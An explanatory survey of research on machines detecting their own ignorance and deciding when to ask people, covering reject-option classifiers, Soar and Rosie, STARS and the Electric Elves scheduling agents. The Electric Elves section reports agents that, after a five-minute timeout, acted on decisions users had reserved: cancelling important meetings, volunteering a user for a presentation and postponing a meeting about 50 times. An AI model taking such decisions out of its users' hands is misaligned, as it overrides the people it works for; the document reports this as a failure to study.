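# What earlier integrated learning programs found out about machines knowing their own ignorance

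## What it takes for a machine to know that it does not know

A knowledge gap is knowledge that a computer system needs to do its task correctly but lacks. Since the 1980s, research programs have tried to build systems that detect their own knowledge gaps and ask a person to fill them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the United States Department of Defense, provided much of the money. Some of the systems were office assistants that kept calendars and sorted email, some learned military planning procedures by watching an expert, and some controlled robots.

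All of the earlier programs needed some form of self-assessment, an estimate of whether the system knows enough to answer or act correctly. Most machine-learning models lack it by default, because they return a prediction for every input, however unfamiliar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, describes this as a drawback where mistakes have serious consequences and a human expert could have handled the case.

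### Three kinds of ignorance

A program may lack the knowledge it needs. A manager tells an office assistant program to send the agenda to the new auditor, but the auditor isn't in the address book. Or the program may have the relevant facts, but they leave more than one option open. The manager wants lunch with Chris, and the address book lists two people named Chris, both of whom the manager writes to every week. Or the program may confidently hold a false belief. Its records put the Tuesday staff meeting in Room 4, but the meeting moved last month and nobody updated the records, so the program sends a visitor to Room 4 without warning that the room might be wrong.

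Research on classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several categories, has names for situations like the missing auditor and the two Chrises. Hendrickx and colleagues speak of *novelty rejection* when a model declines an input that is too unlike its training data, and of *ambiguity rejection* when a model declines because the input falls in a region where it cannot recover the right answer. (They also count as ambiguity the errors of a model too simple for the pattern it has to learn.)

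When a choice is unsettled, the model assigns similar probabilities to two of the competing answers, but detecting novelty requires a model of the training data to compare the new input against. Many common classifiers, such as logistic regression, learn only how the answer depends on the input, so they have no information about which inputs are familiar. Such a classifier may correctly assign similar probabilities to the two Chrises, yet assign a high probability to one answer in a case unlike anything in its training. More examples may eventually cover a novel case, but they don't help with a choice that the available information leaves open. There the system needs another fact, such as a surname, which a person can often supply in one word.

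Neither test catches the mistake about Room 4. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the term *unknown unknowns* for cases in which a model is highly confident and wrong, and looks for those caused by systematic bias in the training data. Its example is an image classifier that misclassifies white dogs. Confidence scores typically don't help find such errors, because the errors have high scores too. The paper's method relies on an outside party who knows the right answers, and uses their feedback to decide where to look next.

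Language models add a complication because they can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put trivia questions to three small open models from 2024. They counted a model as having the knowledge if it consistently answered a direct question correctly, then looked for prompts with the same meaning that drew a wrong answer. To check this classification, they adjusted the models' internal activity to favour correct answers, which cut errors by as much as 22% where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% where it did not. The models made highly certain errors despite having the knowledge at rates from 9% to 43%. In those cases, asking a person would supply information the system already had.

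### Detecting a gap, deciding to ask, using the reply

A gap leads to a useful question only if the system does three separate tasks well. It has to detect the gap, decide whether to ask about it, and use the reply. With the two Chrises, the system first has to notice that two entries match. Then it has to decide whether the lunch matters enough to interrupt a manager who is with a client. Once it has the reply, it has to invite the right Chris and, preferably, keep the answer for next week.

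*Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how much each task can demand of an agent that learns a new job by talking with a person. The agent asks when an instruction is ambiguous or the teacher uses an unfamiliar term. This covers unsettled choices and absent facts, but not confident mistakes. Human teachers have limited patience, so the agent should avoid questions with obvious answers. It must then convert the teacher's reply from ordinary language into something it can act on, fit it in with what it already knows, and have it ready at once, since even a few seconds of processing could disrupt the conversation.

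Success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate mobile phones, scored whether the agents asked enough and how they conducted the exchanges that took place. Most of the agents that could hold a dialogue followed its norms very well once it had begun, but they seldom began one, a pattern the paper calls "polite but lazy". An agent running the model Qwen-3-VL scored 2.4% on the measure of asking. An agent that decides to ask must also choose what to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on agents that write software, therefore measures how much different types of missing information affect the agent's chance of finishing the task.

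### Confidence, calibration and coverage

Detection often yields a number called confidence, which a system attaches to an answer or action and which is meant to track how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it attaches 0.8 are correct. Coverage is the share of cases in which a system answers or acts by itself. It may defer the other cases, which means handing them to a person. Abstention is declining to answer, whether or not anyone else takes over.

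Suppose the assistant sorts ten documents into folders. The table lists them in order of the assistant's confidence, highest first. Each row gives the coverage and accuracy if the assistant filed the documents down to that row and left the rest to a person.

| Document | Confidence | Right folder? | Coverage | Accuracy on filed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 20% | 100% |
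| 3 | 0.92 | yes | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.85 | yes | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.80 | no | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.70 | yes | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.60 | yes | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.45 | no | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.40 | yes | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.35 | no | 100% | 70% |

Filing all ten gives 70% accuracy, and filing only the top four gives 100%. Accuracy usually rises as a system files fewer documents, though here the rise is uneven because document 5 is a fairly confident mistake. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. How much accuracy a system gains by filing less depends on its ranking. A system that ranked its three mistakes last would reach 100% accuracy at 70% coverage, compared with 86% for this one.

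A system can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated. The confidences in the table add up to 7.0 and seven documents are in the right folder, so the average confidence matches the accuracy, although ten cases are far too few for a proper test. Halving every confidence would leave the order and the last two columns unchanged, but the assistant would then greatly understate its chances of being right. Conversely, an assistant that gave every document a confidence of 0.70 would be right on average, but its confidences would not help in choosing which documents to hand over. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a good ranking is often enough for a system that declines everything below some cut-off. If the cut-off is calculated from how bad a wrong answer is compared with declining, a confidence of 0.8 also has to correspond to an 80% chance of being right.

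### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the system's own answer is right, E the cost of an error and Q the cost of a question, and assume for the moment that the person always replies correctly. If the system acts by itself, it errs with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)E. If it asks, it makes no error and the cost is Q. Asking is the cheaper course when

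(1 − p)E > Q,

which is the same as p < 1 − Q/E. If a question costs as much as an error, or more, the system should never ask.

The rule goes back to 1970, when C. K. Chow proposed a cost-based model of rejection and worked out the best strategy for it, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). In Chow's model, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, and the classifier answers only if its highest probability is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether this probability exceeds 0.8, not on whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. The estimate therefore has to be accurate only around the cut-off.

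Suppose a question takes 1 minute of staff time and a misfiled internal document takes 2 minutes to put right. The rule's cut-off is then 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. At p = 0.8, the expected repair time from acting is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes, less than the time a question takes, so the assistant should file the document. Now suppose that clients can open the folders, and that a document in the wrong one takes 200 minutes to put right. The cut-off rises to 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. The expected repair time is 40 minutes at p = 0.8 and still 2 minutes at p = 0.99, so the assistant should ask in both cases.

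With a cut-off of 0.5, the assistant files seven of the ten documents in the table and asks about three. The one error and three questions take 5 minutes in total, compared with 6 for filing everything and 10 for asking about everything. With the 200-minute error, the assistant should ask about all ten, which takes 10 minutes, whereas filing everything would take 600. Calibration matters for this decision, though it did not for the ranking. If the assistant's confidences were half as large, all of them would fall below 0.5, and it would ask ten questions to prevent three two-minute errors.

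In many settings the system can also do nothing. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and could offer to schedule a meeting from it. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Horvitz gave a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants, and compared the expected values. If the program can only act or wait, acting has the higher expected value when the probability exceeds h/(h + b), where h is the harm of an unwanted action and b is the benefit of a wanted one. If it can also ask, there are two cut-offs, because an unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and a question before a wanted action is a small nuisance. LookOut did nothing below the lower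 cut-off, asked between the two, and went ahead above the upper one. The cut-offs change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more harm to a user who is deep in other work, so the cut-off for acting rises.

The basic rule does not account for late, missing or wrong replies. The meeting room may be taken by the time an answer comes. LookOut waited for a period that depended on its estimate of the user's wishes, then withdrew if no reply came. If the person is right with probability a, the expected loss from asking is Q + (1 − a)E, and the condition for asking becomes (a − p)E > Q. The system therefore gains nothing by asking someone less likely to be right than it is, however small Q is. Donmez and Carbonell observed in 2008 that research on learners that request answers usually assumed a single person who never errs, always responds and charges a fixed price or nothing.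 Their method, proactive learning, drops all four assumptions and chooses both whom to ask and what to ask, within a budget. In most of their comparisons it did better than relying on one imperfect person.

The most serious omission is probably the possibility that p is wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reviews work by Fumera and colleagues, which found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. Designers can measure and correct an error that runs through all of a system's estimates, but the false belief about Room 4 is harder to deal with. If the assistant gives that belief a probability of 0.999, even a 200-minute error has an expected loss of only 0.2 minutes, so under the rule the assistant sends the visitor to the wrong room.

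### The programs in time

Soar, a general-purpose reasoning system, dates from the early 1980s, and Electric Elves, a set of assistants that arranged meetings for a research group, from around 2000. In June 2002 DARPA announced an initiative in "cognitive systems" that would be aware of their own behavior and cope with surprises, and the Personalized Assistant that Learns program (PAL) followed in 2003. BBN Technologies won a first contract under the Integrated Learning program in 2006 (Route Fifty, *DARPA awards artificial intelligence work*, 2006), and Air & Space Forces Magazine gave August and September 2010 as the delivery dates for the program's two contractors. DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program began in 2019. "Integrated" meant that one system combined several kinds of learning and reasoning. Ordinary systems integration connects pieces of software, but these components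 also had to share knowledge and reconcile their conclusions (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, *DARPA's Impact on AI*, 2020). In POIROT, one of the Integrated Learning systems, one method could generalize from a user's demonstrations, another could learn by practice, and a third could test hypotheses by experiment (*Goal-Directed Metacontrol for Integrated Procedure Learning*). Having several methods also gives a system a sign of ignorance that a single model lacks, because when two components reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them is wrong. DARPA's solicitation, which Keller summarized in *DARPA takes another look at improving machine learning*, required the software to seek information that would settle such disagreements.

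## Soar and Rosie: treating a reasoning deadlock as a reason to ask

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support all of an agent's reasoning and learning. Programmers build an agent by adding knowledge to it. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) wrote in *Soar* that the ultimate goal of such work was a foundation for generally intelligent systems. A Soar agent recognizes its ignorance when it reaches an impasse, a state in which its knowledge does not determine what to do next. It does not estimate how likely it is to be right. A group around John Laird at the University of Michigan later used Soar to build Rosie, a robot agent that asks a human instructor when it cannot resolve an impasse itself.

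### How a Soar agent gets stuck

A Soar agent keeps its current situation in working memory, including what it perceives and what it is trying to achieve. Its skills are if-then rules, which fire whenever their conditions match the contents of working memory. It chooses between operators, which may be physical actions like moving forward or internal steps like adding two numbers.

Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes the cycle an agent follows to make each decision. After new perceptions arrive, some rules propose operators that suit the situation. Others compare the proposals and produce preferences, for example that operator A is better than B, or that C is unacceptable. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules then apply it by changing working memory or sending a command to the motors. The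 agent may lack the knowledge to propose, compare or apply operators, and Soar has a type of impasse for each of these failures.

| Impasse | What has happened | What the agent usually lacks | What a solution adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | An action that fits the situation | A rule that proposes one |
| Tie or conflict | Rules propose several operators, and the preferences are insufficient or contradictory | A reason to prefer one of them | A rule that compares them |
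| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next | A way to carry it out | A rule that applies it |

An office assistant built in Soar could reach a tie when choosing between two people named Chris. It could also select an operator, such as sending the agenda to an auditor, and be unable to carry it out because the auditor was missing from the address book. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, describes these as typed impasses, meaning that the agent has a record of which failure occurred, so its rules can respond to that specific failure.

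An impasse does not prove that the agent is ignorant. Laird notes that an operator also stays selected when its action takes time, in which case the agent should wait. Programmers also rely on impasses to break large tasks into parts. A robot may select "fetch" although no rule carries it out directly, and the resulting impasse triggers rules that find the object, go to it and pick it up. An agent that questioned a person at every impasse would therefore ask far too many questions.

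When an impasse arises, Soar opens a substate (older papers call it a subgoal), a separate workspace for producing the missing knowledge. The same decision cycle runs there. The agent can search its memories, plan, simulate the effects of its actions or interact with a person, and if it gets stuck again, another substate opens below the first. Meanwhile, the agent still responds to changes in the world. For example, if it is choosing between several blocks and somebody takes away all but one, the impasse disappears.

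When the substate produces a result, a learning process called chunking turns it into a new rule. Suppose a robot has to reach the kitchen from a hallway with two doors and has no reason to prefer either. In the substate, it simulates going through each door, finds that the left one leads closer to the kitchen, and records a preference for it. Chunking then traces back through this reasoning to find which facts about the original situation it depended on, in this case the robot's location, its destination and where the doors lead. Those facts become the rule's conditions, and the preference becomes its action. The rule ignores the color of the hallway because the reasoning didn't use it. The next time the robot is in that position, the rule fires immediately and no impasse occurs.

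### From an impasse to a question

Soar does not by itself make an agent ask a person for help, so Rosie's designers had to supply the knowledge to do so. Their first robot was an arm over a table, with a depth camera and some small foam blocks. Four areas of the tabletop represented a pantry, a stove, a table and a garbage bin, and software simulated details such as the pantry door. Rosie began with a few primitive actions, such as picking up a block or opening a door, and the instructor typed to it in a chat window.

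Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016), in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, name three problems that such a learner has to solve: when to ask, what to ask, and how to integrate the reply with what it already knows. Their agent uses reasoning in the substate to solve all three. It asks when it reaches an impasse or a search of its memory fails. To choose the question, it works out which part of its knowledge of the task is missing. It also saves a note of where that part belongs so that it can later put the reply there.

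Their example is the command "store the blue cylinder", given to an agent that can recognize blue cylinders and understands "in" but has no knowledge of the verb "store". The agent parses the sentence, searches its memory for a use of "store" with an object, and finds none. It then creates an entry for a new task, with an open slot for the object. To perform the task, it must first describe the state that the task should bring about, but the entry contains no goal. The agent saves the entry and asks the instructor for the goal. The instructor replies that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry closed, and the agent adds both conditions to the entry.

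The agent can now recognize success but has no rules for achieving it. This produces an impasse, so it asks for an action. The instructor tells it to open the pantry. The agent opens it, adds the action to the entry, finds that the goal has still not been met and gets stuck again. This continues until the cylinder is in the pantry and the door is shut. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) includes a complete exchange of this kind about a red cylinder. The agent asked one question about the goal and four about what to do next, and the instructor answered the last by telling it that it had finished.

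After completing an instructed task, Rosie recalls the starting situation, simulates the instructed actions and works out why they led to the goal. Chunking compiles this explanation into rules. One rule has Rosie close the pantry if it is storing an object, the object is in the pantry and the pantry is open. The rules depend on conditions like these rather than on the order of the instructions, so if Rosie finds the pantry already open, it does not try to open it. The learned procedure also leaves out unnecessary steps. If the instructor has Rosie set a cylinder down in the pantry on the way to the garbage, the learned procedure takes the cylinder straight to the garbage.

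In Mohan and Laird's version, Rosie also simulates sequences of actions up to a fixed length, and asks the instructor for the next action only if none of them reaches the goal. With no search, an agent learning to store an object depended entirely on instructions. With a search four actions deep, it found the whole solution without asking for any actions, but used more computing time. It still had to ask for the goal, because simulation can't reveal what a person means by "store". The researchers set the search depth in advance, and left for future work an agent that would weigh the expected effort of more search against the effort of asking a question.

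### How much teaching Rosie needed

Mohan and Laird measured how soon the agent stopped asking questions. They worked mostly in simulation, and a sample of the same scenarios gave consistent results on the real arm. They taught five tasks separately, each over several episodes with randomly chosen commands and starting positions. They turned the search off so that the agent had to ask about every unknown step. Most of the interactions came in the first few episodes. Even for "place", a task with 128 possible commands, the number fell to one per episode after six episodes, and that one was presumably the command itself.

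This speed comes from a strong assumption about what to generalize. Rosie assumes that anything named in the command can be replaced, and that everything else is a fixed part of the task. From "store the red cylinder", it learns that storing means putting an object in the pantry, whatever the object is. A version without this assumption needed more episodes. In a second experiment, the agent learned seven tasks in a row. Once it knew how to place an object, it needed fewer interactions to learn tasks that include placing, such as stacking and cooking.

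Mohan, Kirk and Laird varied what the agent knew at the start. An agent that knew no colors, shapes or prepositions began side conversations to learn them, while one that already knew them did not. The instructor therefore did not have to keep track of what the agent knew. After one lesson on each of three tasks, the agent could carry out every version of the command in the test scene (16 for two of the tasks and four for the third).

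Games require different questions, because Rosie has to learn the legal moves as well as the goal. For the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides tiles around a small grid, it asks which verb a move involves, which things the move applies to and what conditions they must meet. It then searches for a solution by itself. Laird, Mohan and colleagues (2019) report in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* that Rosie handles more than 30 games and puzzles, along with simple cooking and delivery tasks, and that it starts a new exchange whenever it encounters a new word.

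Instruction in words can be laborious. Describing the goal of the Eight Puzzle alone took 69 words, according to Kirk, Mininger and Laird (2016) in *Learning task goals interactively with visual demonstrations*. When they had the teacher set up an example of the finished state instead, most of the tasks they tried took fewer words to teach. Rosie later learned more elaborate tasks. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning*, Mininger and Laird (2022) taught it to patrol a simulated barracks, which involved conditional branches and loops.

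### Mistakes that cause no impasse

Soar's decision procedure tests whether the preferences settle a choice, but not whether the rules behind them are true. Impasses therefore reveal missing knowledge and unsettled choices, but not wrong rules, which can settle a choice as firmly as correct ones. For example, an assistant with an outdated record of a meeting room would send its visitor there without reaching an impasse.

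Mohan and Laird concede that their method cannot learn a version of "store" that depends on the kind of food. In their example, eggs and rice belong in different places in Rosie's kitchen. If the instructor teaches the task with rice, Rosie has a complete procedure for eggs as well, so it would put them in the pantry without reaching the impasse that would lead it to ask a question.

Chunking can make such mistakes permanent. Laird says the current version ensures that each new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. If that reasoning began from a mistaken reply, the rule preserves the mistake and removes the impasse that would have made the agent ask again. The experiments did not test this, because Mohan and Laird assumed an instructor who makes no errors. Agents that learn from rewards have a similar problem. They attach a number to each operator and use these numbers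 to choose when their other preferences would leave a tie, so they may act on a poor estimate instead of reaching an impasse.

Rosie keeps working until the goal holds, so a wrong action may take it into a situation for which it has no rule, where it gets stuck and asks for help. It can't detect a wrong goal this way, because it checks its work against that goal. Kirk, Mininger and Laird faced this problem when Rosie inferred goals from demonstrations, since its first guess was often wrong. They had Rosie state every guess in simple English as soon as it formed one, so that the teacher could correct it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the first guess omitted two facts about which block rests on which and included two irrelevant relations, and fixing it took three corrections.

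Errors in perception can also go unnoticed. A classifier labels each object with properties such as "red" or "triangle", and Rosie's rules treat the labels as facts. Laird, Mohan and colleagues write that Rosie does not represent uncertainty about what it perceives and depends on accurate sensors and a constrained environment. If the classifier labels an orange block red, Rosie can match that block to the command "pick up the red block" and pick up the wrong one. Other robots used confidence thresholds to decide when to stop, which might catch some of these cases.

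An agent that relies on impasses also discovers a gap in its knowledge only when it reaches it. Rosie has already opened the pantry when it finds that it does not know the next step. That is harmless with foam blocks, but it would not be with every task. DaSe Lab's *Towards Undifferentiated Cognitive Agents*, a project funded by the Air Force from 2018 to 2022, planned an agent that would read written task instructions and ask its trainers about gaps in its knowledge.

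In his own assessment of Soar against the capabilities that a general agent should have, Laird gives it a "no" for self-awareness and a "partial" for metacognition, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. Soar has built-in support for reasoning about what to do, but to reason about what it knows, an agent needs additional knowledge that many Soar agents do not have.

### Asking a language model before a person

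Rosie's questions take up an instructor's time, and most people would give the same answers to many of them. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) added a language model's responses to what a simulated office robot learned from, alongside its own search and human instruction. The next version, STARS, sends the question about a task's goal to the language model first, as described in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023).

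The agent's prompt includes examples in the plain wording that it can parse, and the model returns several candidate goals. The agent simulates using each one to check whether it can interpret the sentence, see every object mentioned, and do what the goal requires with those objects. A goal that puts the dish rack in a cabinet fails if no cabinet is in view or the robot cannot grab a rack. The agent then returns the failed goal to the model with the reason it failed and collects new candidates. A second model picks the most reasonable candidate. In the supervised version, the agent then asks a person whether this goal is correct. If the answer is no, it offers another, and the person has to describe the goal only after rejecting every candidate.

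The experiments used GPT-3 to generate and repair goals and GPT-4 to choose among them. A simulated robot tidied a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries and cleared 12 objects from an office desk. The baseline was the group's earlier method, which used similar prompts but had no checks or repairs.

| Task | Model's goals the robot could not use (STARS) | Completion without a person, baseline | Completion without a person, STARS | Words from a supervising person, baseline | Words from a supervising person, STARS |
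|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | over 70% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Groceries | 58% | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Office | 85% | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

Both methods completed every task when a person supervised. After a supervised lesson with STARS, the robot could repeat the whole job when told only "tidy kitchen", with no help from a person or a language model.

The number of words the person had to say fell more than the number of interruptions. In the kitchen, the commands that assigned the work accounted for 14 of the person's inputs and 76 of the words under each method. Excluding those commands, feedback fell from 327 words to 51, but the number of responses fell only from 78 to 51, each a single word. If the main burden of a question is the interruption, the saving was about a third. Interruptions remained frequent because the supervised agent asked for confirmation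 of every goal. The unsupervised agent asked for none, so neither version singled out the goals that most needed a person. The experiment also did not include Rosie's original arrangement, in which the person describes every goal, so it does not measure the saving against that.

The three checks catch goals that the robot cannot act on, but not goals that are feasible and wrong. In the kitchen, every goal STARS used was at least reasonable, yet unsupervised task completion reached only 77.5%. The researchers had defined dishes on the table as dirty, but the robot could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one, so a plan to put a mug from the table into the cupboard would pass all three checks. When the researchers gave the selecting model some background, including that these dishes were dirty, completion rose to 92.5%. Kirk and colleagues say a person in the loop ensures correct learning. The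 agent learns from a single trial, so it could otherwise keep a wrong goal and repeat it.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and current models would probably suggest fewer unusable goals. A person would still be needed, because some people keep cereal in the cupboard and others in the pantry, and a language model can't determine which applies unless someone specifies it.

Later projects use language models for other parts of the work. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) uses one to turn a problem described in ordinary language into a specification that an existing reasoning system can use. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a language model translates between a person's words and a Soar agent's symbols, and the agent learns from the person to work more independently. *NL2GenSym*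 (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from natural-language descriptions.

*CogRec* (2025), which recommends products or other items to users, stays closest to the original use of impasses. When its rules cannot settle a decision, the agent suspends its reasoning and sends a description of the impasse to a language model. Chunking then turns the model's advice into a permanent rule. The adviser is always available, but the trigger for asking is the same as Rosie's. If the advice is bad, the new rule prevents the impasse that would have made the agent ask again.

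## Electric Elves: what happens when the person does not answer

In the experiments with Rosie, an instructor was always available to reply. Office workers are often driving, in another meeting or away from their phones, so an agent that needs an answer from one of them may not get it in time. Electric Elves, a set of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, ran into this problem in daily use. Its agents rearranged meetings, and one missing answer could leave a whole group waiting in a room. The researchers responded with a theory of adjustable autonomy, in which an agent changes how much it decides by itself from case to case.

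### An agent for each member of the group

DARPA funded the project through its Control of Agent-Based Systems program, according to the Information Sciences Institute. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reports that almost a dozen personal agents were continually active for seven months. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2002) reports that ten people in one research group used the agents heavily between June and December 2000.

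*Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes agents that each acted for one person. The researchers called each agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user through their calendar and computer activity, infrared signals inside the building, and a GPS receiver outside it. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday sent a message asking whether to delay the meeting, cancel it or let it go ahead, and passed the answer to the other participants. It could also order lunch and offer its user as the speaker at a research meeting. The agents chose the speaker by auction, with bids that stated whether each person was able and willing to present.

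Most of what Friday didn't know concerned its user's intentions. The GPS receiver might show that the user was still across town ten minutes before a meeting, but not whether the user meant to arrive late or skip it. The user could quickly tell Friday which, if the question reached them.

### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

The first design followed CAP, an earlier assistant that learned how its user liked to schedule meetings. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether to make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests that end in a result. One tree chose an action, and the other chose whether Friday should take it alone or ask first.

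Early tests went well, but the second tree did not account for users who failed to answer. If its output was to ask the user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply, even while the other participants sat in the meeting room without hearing from it. The tree could correctly predict that the user wanted to make the decision even when the user was unavailable to make it.

The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday took the action that the first tree had chosen. This improved its performance but also gave it control of decisions that the user had wanted to keep. Friday had asked because the user did not trust it with that kind of case, and its judgment was no better after five minutes without a reply.

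Scerri and colleagues describe four failures that followed. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of the division because it had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples. Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose an action. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for an unwanted presentation. It had learned a bad rule from a few examples, and although it asked him first, it followed the rule when the time ran out.

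In the remaining failure, which had a different cause, one agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. The agent applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else. The agent also made each decision separately, so it never compared a long series of short delays with a single longer one.

A different fixed limit would not have solved the problem, because reply times varied too widely. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box on their workstation, an hour to answer a message on a handheld computer, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If the chance of a reply stays the same from minute to minute, as the researchers assumed in their calculations, a five-minute limit gives the user a 63% chance of answering in time at the workstation, 8% on the handheld and less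 than 0.2% for the presentation. The agent would then settle nearly every question about presentations by its own rule.

### Putting a price on waiting

The replacement was a plan made in advance, which Scerri and colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy. It sets out who holds a decision, for how long, and what happens if no answer comes. It can pass control from the agent to a person and back, and it can include steps that allow more time for a decision, such as postponing the meeting.

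To compare plans, the researchers calculated the expected utility of each, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let Q_user(t) be the expected value of a decision that the user makes at time t, and Q_agent(t) the same for the agent. These values already include the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. W(t) is the total cost to the team of having no decision until time t, and P(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment. A reply at time t is then worth Q_user(t) − W(t). If the agent asks, waits until time T and then acts, the expected utility is

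EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_agent(T) − W(T)],

where S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. The integral averages over replies that arrive in time, and the second part covers silence. Setting T to zero gives the value of acting at once. If T is infinite, the second part disappears, which leaves the value of asking and waiting.

A postponement changes the cost of waiting. If the agent postpones the meeting by L minutes at time d, and the change itself costs C, the cost at any later time t becomes

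W(d) + [W(t − L) − W(d − L)] + C.

The team has already incurred the cost up to time d, and the disruption adds C. After that, costs build up only as fast as they would have L minutes earlier.

LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, could withdraw a question that got no reply, since a missing calendar entry affected mainly its own user. When Friday, the Electric Elves assistant, stayed silent, it affected everyone in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues found that their model gives the same answer as Horvitz's about when to ask if waiting does no harm, but that the best choice can change as the harm from waiting grows.

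### Three plans compared

Suppose a meeting is due to start and Friday's user is still at a desk elsewhere in the building. A decision by the user would be worth 50 to the team, and a decision by Friday would be worth 15. The user has an even chance of replying in each five-minute period, and any reply arrives at the end of the period. Keeping the others waiting subtracts a total of 5 from the decision's value after five minutes, 30 after ten and 180 after fifteen, when they give up and the loss stops growing.

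If Friday asks and waits, half of the replies come after five minutes and are worth 50 − 5 = 45. A quarter come after ten minutes and are worth 20. The rest come too late and are worth 50 − 180 = −130. The expected utility is

0.5 × 45 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × (−130) = −5.

If Friday asks and then acts after five minutes of silence, the expected utility is

0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × (15 − 5) = 27.5.

Friday could instead respond to those five minutes of silence by moving the start to 15 minutes after the original time, at a cost of 10. That gives the user ten more minutes, and a 75% chance of replying within them, while the others get on with something else. If there is still no reply at the new start time, Friday acts. The expected utility is

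0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 15 − 5 − 10) ≈ 35.6.

The table adds two variations. In one, Friday is likely to do something harmful, such as cancel an important meeting, so its decision is worth −100 on average. In the other, the user is away from the desk and has only a 10% chance of replying in each period.

| Plan | User at desk, routine decision | User at desk, risky decision | User away, routine decision |
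|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 15 | −100 | 15 |
| Ask and wait | −5 | −5 | −99 |
| Ask, then act | 27.5 | −30 | 13.5 |
| Ask, delay, then act | 35.6 | 21.3 | 10.5 |

The five-minute limit is clearly better than waiting when the decision is routine, but worse when Friday's own choice is dangerous. In that case, postponing the meeting is the only plan with a positive value. If the user is away, a reply is so unlikely that Friday does best to act at once. In the first column, postponing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 26.25. Scerri and colleagues note that rescheduling a small, informal meeting costs far less than rescheduling one in a full lecture room at 5 p.m. on a Friday.

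Their own estimates for the Elves show a similar pattern. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and adding a delay raised this only to 42.05. Acting at once scored 14.8, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. If the user was outside the department, a delay lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. When a user outside the department had only a passive role in a large meeting, asking and then acting scored 14.6, no better than acting at once, and a delay lowered the score to 7.7.

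Waiting indefinitely scored about −60 million for the small meeting with the user outside the department, and far worse for large meetings. These scores exaggerate the harm of a missed meeting because the researchers assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. When replies are slow, the penalty grows much faster than the chance of continued silence shrinks. The ranking is still plausible for people already sitting in a meeting room.

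The shape of that curve also determines whether an agent should ever take a decision back from the user. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because its prospects don't change. It has a reason to take the decision back if the harm starts to grow faster, a reply becomes less likely, or its own decision becomes nearly as good as the user's. A delay is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who is out of reach won't use it.

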